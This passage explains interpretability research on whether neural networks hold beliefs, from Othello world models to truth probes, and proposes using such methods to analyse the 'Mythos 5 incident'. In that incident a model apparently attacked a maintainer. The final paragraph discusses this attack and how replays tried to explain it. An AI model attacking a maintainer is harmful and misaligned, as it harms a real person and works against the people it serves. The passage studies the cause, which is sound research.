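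Researchers have found something like beliefs in at least one small network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the stored position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This is good evidence that the network used the stored position to predict moves.

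Abstract beliefs are harder to identify. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect whether a statement was true often failed when the researchers added "not" to the statements. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief. The state should usually be accurate, fit coherently with the model's other beliefs, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. A probe that merely predicts the right answer meets only some of these requirements.

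Such methods could help settle what happened in the replays of the Mythos 5 incident. The researchers changed the information in the summary, but they could infer the model's beliefs only from its answers and reasoning. If they could identify an internal state that represents the maintainer as a real person, they could check whether it stays active while the model attacks, and strengthen it to see whether the attack stops. If the attack continues, the model's problem is not a mistaken belief about the maintainer. If the state is active only when someone asks a direct question, a mistaken belief could still explain the attack, because the added facts may never have influenced the part of the model that chose what to do.
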